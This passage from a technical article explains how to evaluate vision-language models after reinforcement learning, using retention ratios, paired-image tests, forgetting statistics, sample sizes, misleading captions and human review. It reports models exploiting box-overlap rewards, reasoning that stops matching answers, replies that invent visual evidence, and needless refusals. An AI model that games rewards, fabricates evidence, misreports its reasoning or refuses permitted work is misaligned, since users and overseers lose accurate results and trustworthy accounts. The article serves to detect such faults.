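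The correction makes the result less precise because it divides one small difference by another. Even with 1,901 questions, the 95% interval for BLINK runs from 0.09 to 0.45. The result also depends on the chance level, which can be debatable. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, retention is 0.79 if chance is taken as 0% and −0.26 if it is taken as 50%.

Retention can also look better when a model has got worse. After Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on plots alone, its accuracy on BLINK dropped from 53.6% to 45.7% with images and from 41.6% to 36.3% without them. Its retention fell from 0.25 to −0.18, which could be mistaken for greater reliance on images. Developers should report both accuracies alongside the retention ratio.

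### Training without images

Testing a model with the images removed can't show where a gain came from. On geometry questions, the small base model kept 39% of its accuracy without the images. After training with grey rectangles in place of images, it kept 33%, so by this test it had come to depend more on images, even though that training included none.

To find how much of a gain comes from training on real images, a developer needs to train a second model with grey rectangles in place of the images and everything else unchanged, as Ye and colleagues did in their geometry experiment. The developer then tests both models with real images and subtracts the second model's score from the first's. In the geometry experiment, the difference was a little under half of the total gain.

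One pair of runs may be enough when the effect is large. Ye and colleagues found differences of 33.5 to 38.0 points in four repetitions on plots. A difference of 2 or 3 points would need more runs.

### Paired images

A test can also require the model to use the image. To do this, Ye and colleagues pair plots that differ in one visual fact and ask the same question about both. In the K8 pair, for example, the x-coordinate of the lowest point is −1 in the first plot and 6 in the second. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

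A model that ignores the image uses only the question, which is the same for both plots. If it always gives its most likely answer, it must give the same answer twice. The correct answer is −1 for the first plot and 6 for the second, so the model can get at most one of them right. Such a model could get half the plots right when each is scored separately, but it can't solve any pair when both answers must be correct.

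The proof requires that no answer is correct for both images and that the model doesn't sample its answers at random. With random sampling, a model that guessed among the 14 coordinates used in these plots would solve about one pair in 196.

A score above zero means that the image affected the answer, but the model may have reacted to an accidental difference between the two files. To guard against this, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two versions by features such as file size. They accepted a set of plots for their final test only if the classifiers did little better than chance.

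Pair scores are also usually lower than single-image scores, because the model must get both images right. A model that is right on 90% of single images solves about 81% of pairs if its errors are independent, so pair scores are comparable only with other pair scores. The pair test revealed the decline in finding named points while geometry scores stayed high.

For a model that draws boxes, a developer could move a button on a screenshot, keep the instruction the same, and require the centre of the model's box, which counts as the click, to land on the button in both versions. This would also catch a wide box drawn over two candidate buttons, since its centre falls on neither. The test is harder to run on photographs because someone has to edit them or find matching ones.

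### Gains and losses that cancel

A battery of capability tests covers many skills in less depth, including skills the reward never involved. Phan and colleagues compared published reasoning models with their base models on six such tests, which covered everyday knowledge, image aesthetics, small details, visual recognition, reading and distorted images. For a model trained on IoU, the battery should at least cover reading, counting, description, multiple-choice questions and requests for objects that aren't there. Each ability should be scored separately, because in Phan and colleagues' own training run the average score rose while the model got worse at locating objects.

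Even the score for one ability can hide changes in which questions the model gets right. In one long geometry run by Ye and colleagues, the number of correct answers out of 601 rose by only 3 between steps 100 and 400, but 70 answers went from wrong to right and 67 from right to wrong.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting what a model learns and what it forgets separately, since learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. In almost 30 comparisons of text models before and after further training, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting. After instruction tuning, forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge.

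Some of these changes are just luck. For questions with *k* options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of items lost by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

The fraction estimates how many items the model first got right by guessing. With four options and 60% accuracy before and after, it is 0.4/3, or 13.3%. Multiplying by the later error rate of 40% gives 5.3%. If the model went from right to wrong on 10% of the items, this method would subtract the 5.3% and count the remaining 4.7% as real forgetting.

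That correction is probably too small. Items the model had to guess are harder than average, and if it still doesn't know the answers, it will get 75% of them wrong, not 40%. Chance losses are then 13.3% × 0.75, or 10%. So a model whose knowledge hadn't changed could lose 10% of the items and gain another 10% by guessing.

It is safer to measure chance variation directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. If two samples from the base model differ on 12% of items and the trained model differs from the base on 13%, chance could account for nearly all of the difference.

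### How many items does a two-point drop need?

Suppose a developer would hold back a model that had lost two points on reading. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. With one answer per question, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(L + G - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

*L* is the share of items lost, *G* is the share gained, and δ is the drop to be detected, here 0.02. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

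| Items lost | Items gained | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 1.5% | about 970 |
| 6% | 4% | about 1,950 |
| 11% | 9% | about 3,900 |

All three rows describe the same two-point drop, but the drop is harder to detect when more answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If the developer tested each model on a separate set of questions, each set would need about 8,400 questions to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 68%.

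A battery of tests needs more items because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent abilities and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lowering each rate to 0.5% raises the middle row to about 3,300 items. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, applied a similar correction to a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

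Questions about the same photograph also aren't independent, so ten questions on each of 200 photographs give a developer less information than 2,000 questions on separate photographs. The usual remedy is to resample whole photographs when calculating the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, the developer needs four times as many items to achieve the reported precision.

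A small test will rarely detect a drop in performance, so failing to find a significant one is not evidence that there was none. The developer has to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval rules out a larger one. Ye and colleagues did something similar with a band of 5 points either way. On 600 pairs, the change in their small model's score for finding named points had a 90% interval from −0.3 to +4.0. That interval lies inside the band, so they could call the result equivalent to no change within 5 points.

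### Other metrics for the same answers

For models that predict bounding boxes, the easiest test is to rescore the saved answers. A developer who trained on IoU can calculate how often the centre of the predicted box lands in the target, separately for small and large targets, along with the median box size and the number of boxes per object. The best reason to do this comes from Zhou and colleagues' screenshot experiment, in which click accuracy fell while IoU rose.

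These metrics all rely on the same annotated boxes, so they share any mistakes in the annotations. Yuan and colleagues used a more informative test on web pages, letting the click go through and recording what happened. This comes closest to measuring what users want, but it requires a working copy of each application.

### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested whether false text could override what a model sees. For a question about how many chairs are in a picture, they picked a wrong option at random and added a caption such as "This is an image with five chairs." In a second version, they put the same mistake at the start of the model's reasoning. In a third, they closed the reasoning section immediately, so the model had to answer directly.

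Both kinds of false text substantially lowered the accuracy of five published reasoning models, all trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding "but I could be wrong" to the caption restored some of the lost accuracy. Forcing the models to choose an answer doesn't seem to explain the errors, because accuracy tended to fall further when they could answer "I'm not sure". Closed models from OpenAI and Google were less easily misled, though one called a cooler a "bucket" to match the caption.

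A model's confidence on the normal prompt is a poor substitute for this test. Zhao and colleagues used the probability each model gave to the correct option to predict which answers would survive a false caption. The AUC was between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so Zhao and colleagues also trained the Qwen model themselves, with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose during training, even on prompts with false text, but consistency fell, meaning that the reasoning led less often to the answer the model gave. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* includes a reply with reasoning that there is one curtain in the picture, followed by the correct answer, two. A developer who measured only accuracy under false captions would have missed this decline.

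Another language model judged consistency, and three different judges agreed on 89% to 94% of replies. The measure is limited because reasoning can lead to the right option without influencing the model's choice. The published models that best resisted false text were also the least consistent. A model can resist planted reasoning by ignoring it when answering, so accuracy and consistency need to be read together. Results also varied widely between training runs with different random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets.

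Closing the reasoning section, so that the model answers directly, can help to locate a loss in accuracy. On about 310 multi-step questions about spatial relations, the base model scored 61.2%. One reasoning model scored 54.4% when it reasoned and 60.5% when it answered directly, and another scored 56.0% and 61.2%. Most of their apparent loss therefore came from the reasoning step, although each model regained fewer than 20 questions by answering directly.

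These changes all alter the text, but a developer could also test a model that draws boxes by making a simple change to the image. If the developer adds a 200-pixel-wide blank strip to the left of a screenshot 1,000 pixels wide, a button centred at pixel 500 moves to pixel 700 of 1,200. On Qwen's scale from 0 to 1000, its horizontal coordinate should change from 500 to about 583. A program can calculate every correct answer, so the test needs no new annotation.

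### Which replies should people read?

Human reviewers can notice failures that no automatic test covers, and they need fewer examples if they choose those where the reward rose most. Yao and colleagues apply the same idea by calculating the failure rate among replies that earn more reward than the earlier model's. They used a large model as the judge because they had hundreds of checkpoints and thousands of samples to assess, whereas reviewing one finished model takes much less work.

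Reviewers should see the image and both models' replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote which or how much reward each earned. They then choose the better reply and explain why. The sample should also include some replies picked at random, because reviewers can't estimate how common a fault is overall from high-reward replies alone.

Yao and colleagues' categories suggest checking for invented visual evidence, templated responses that ignore the request, and wrong decisions such as needless refusals. In one of their chart examples, the model answers correctly but invents the evidence.

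If 5% of the high-reward replies share a fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty reply. If only 1% share it, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. At two minutes per comparison, the smaller sample takes 2 hours to check and the larger one takes 10.

Human review by five readers was enough to reveal the damage in the summariser trained on ROUGE. Boxes are harder to judge, since a reviewer may accept a slightly wide box around a button without noticing that the box's centre falls outside the button. Drawing the click point on the screenshot would make that mistake visible.
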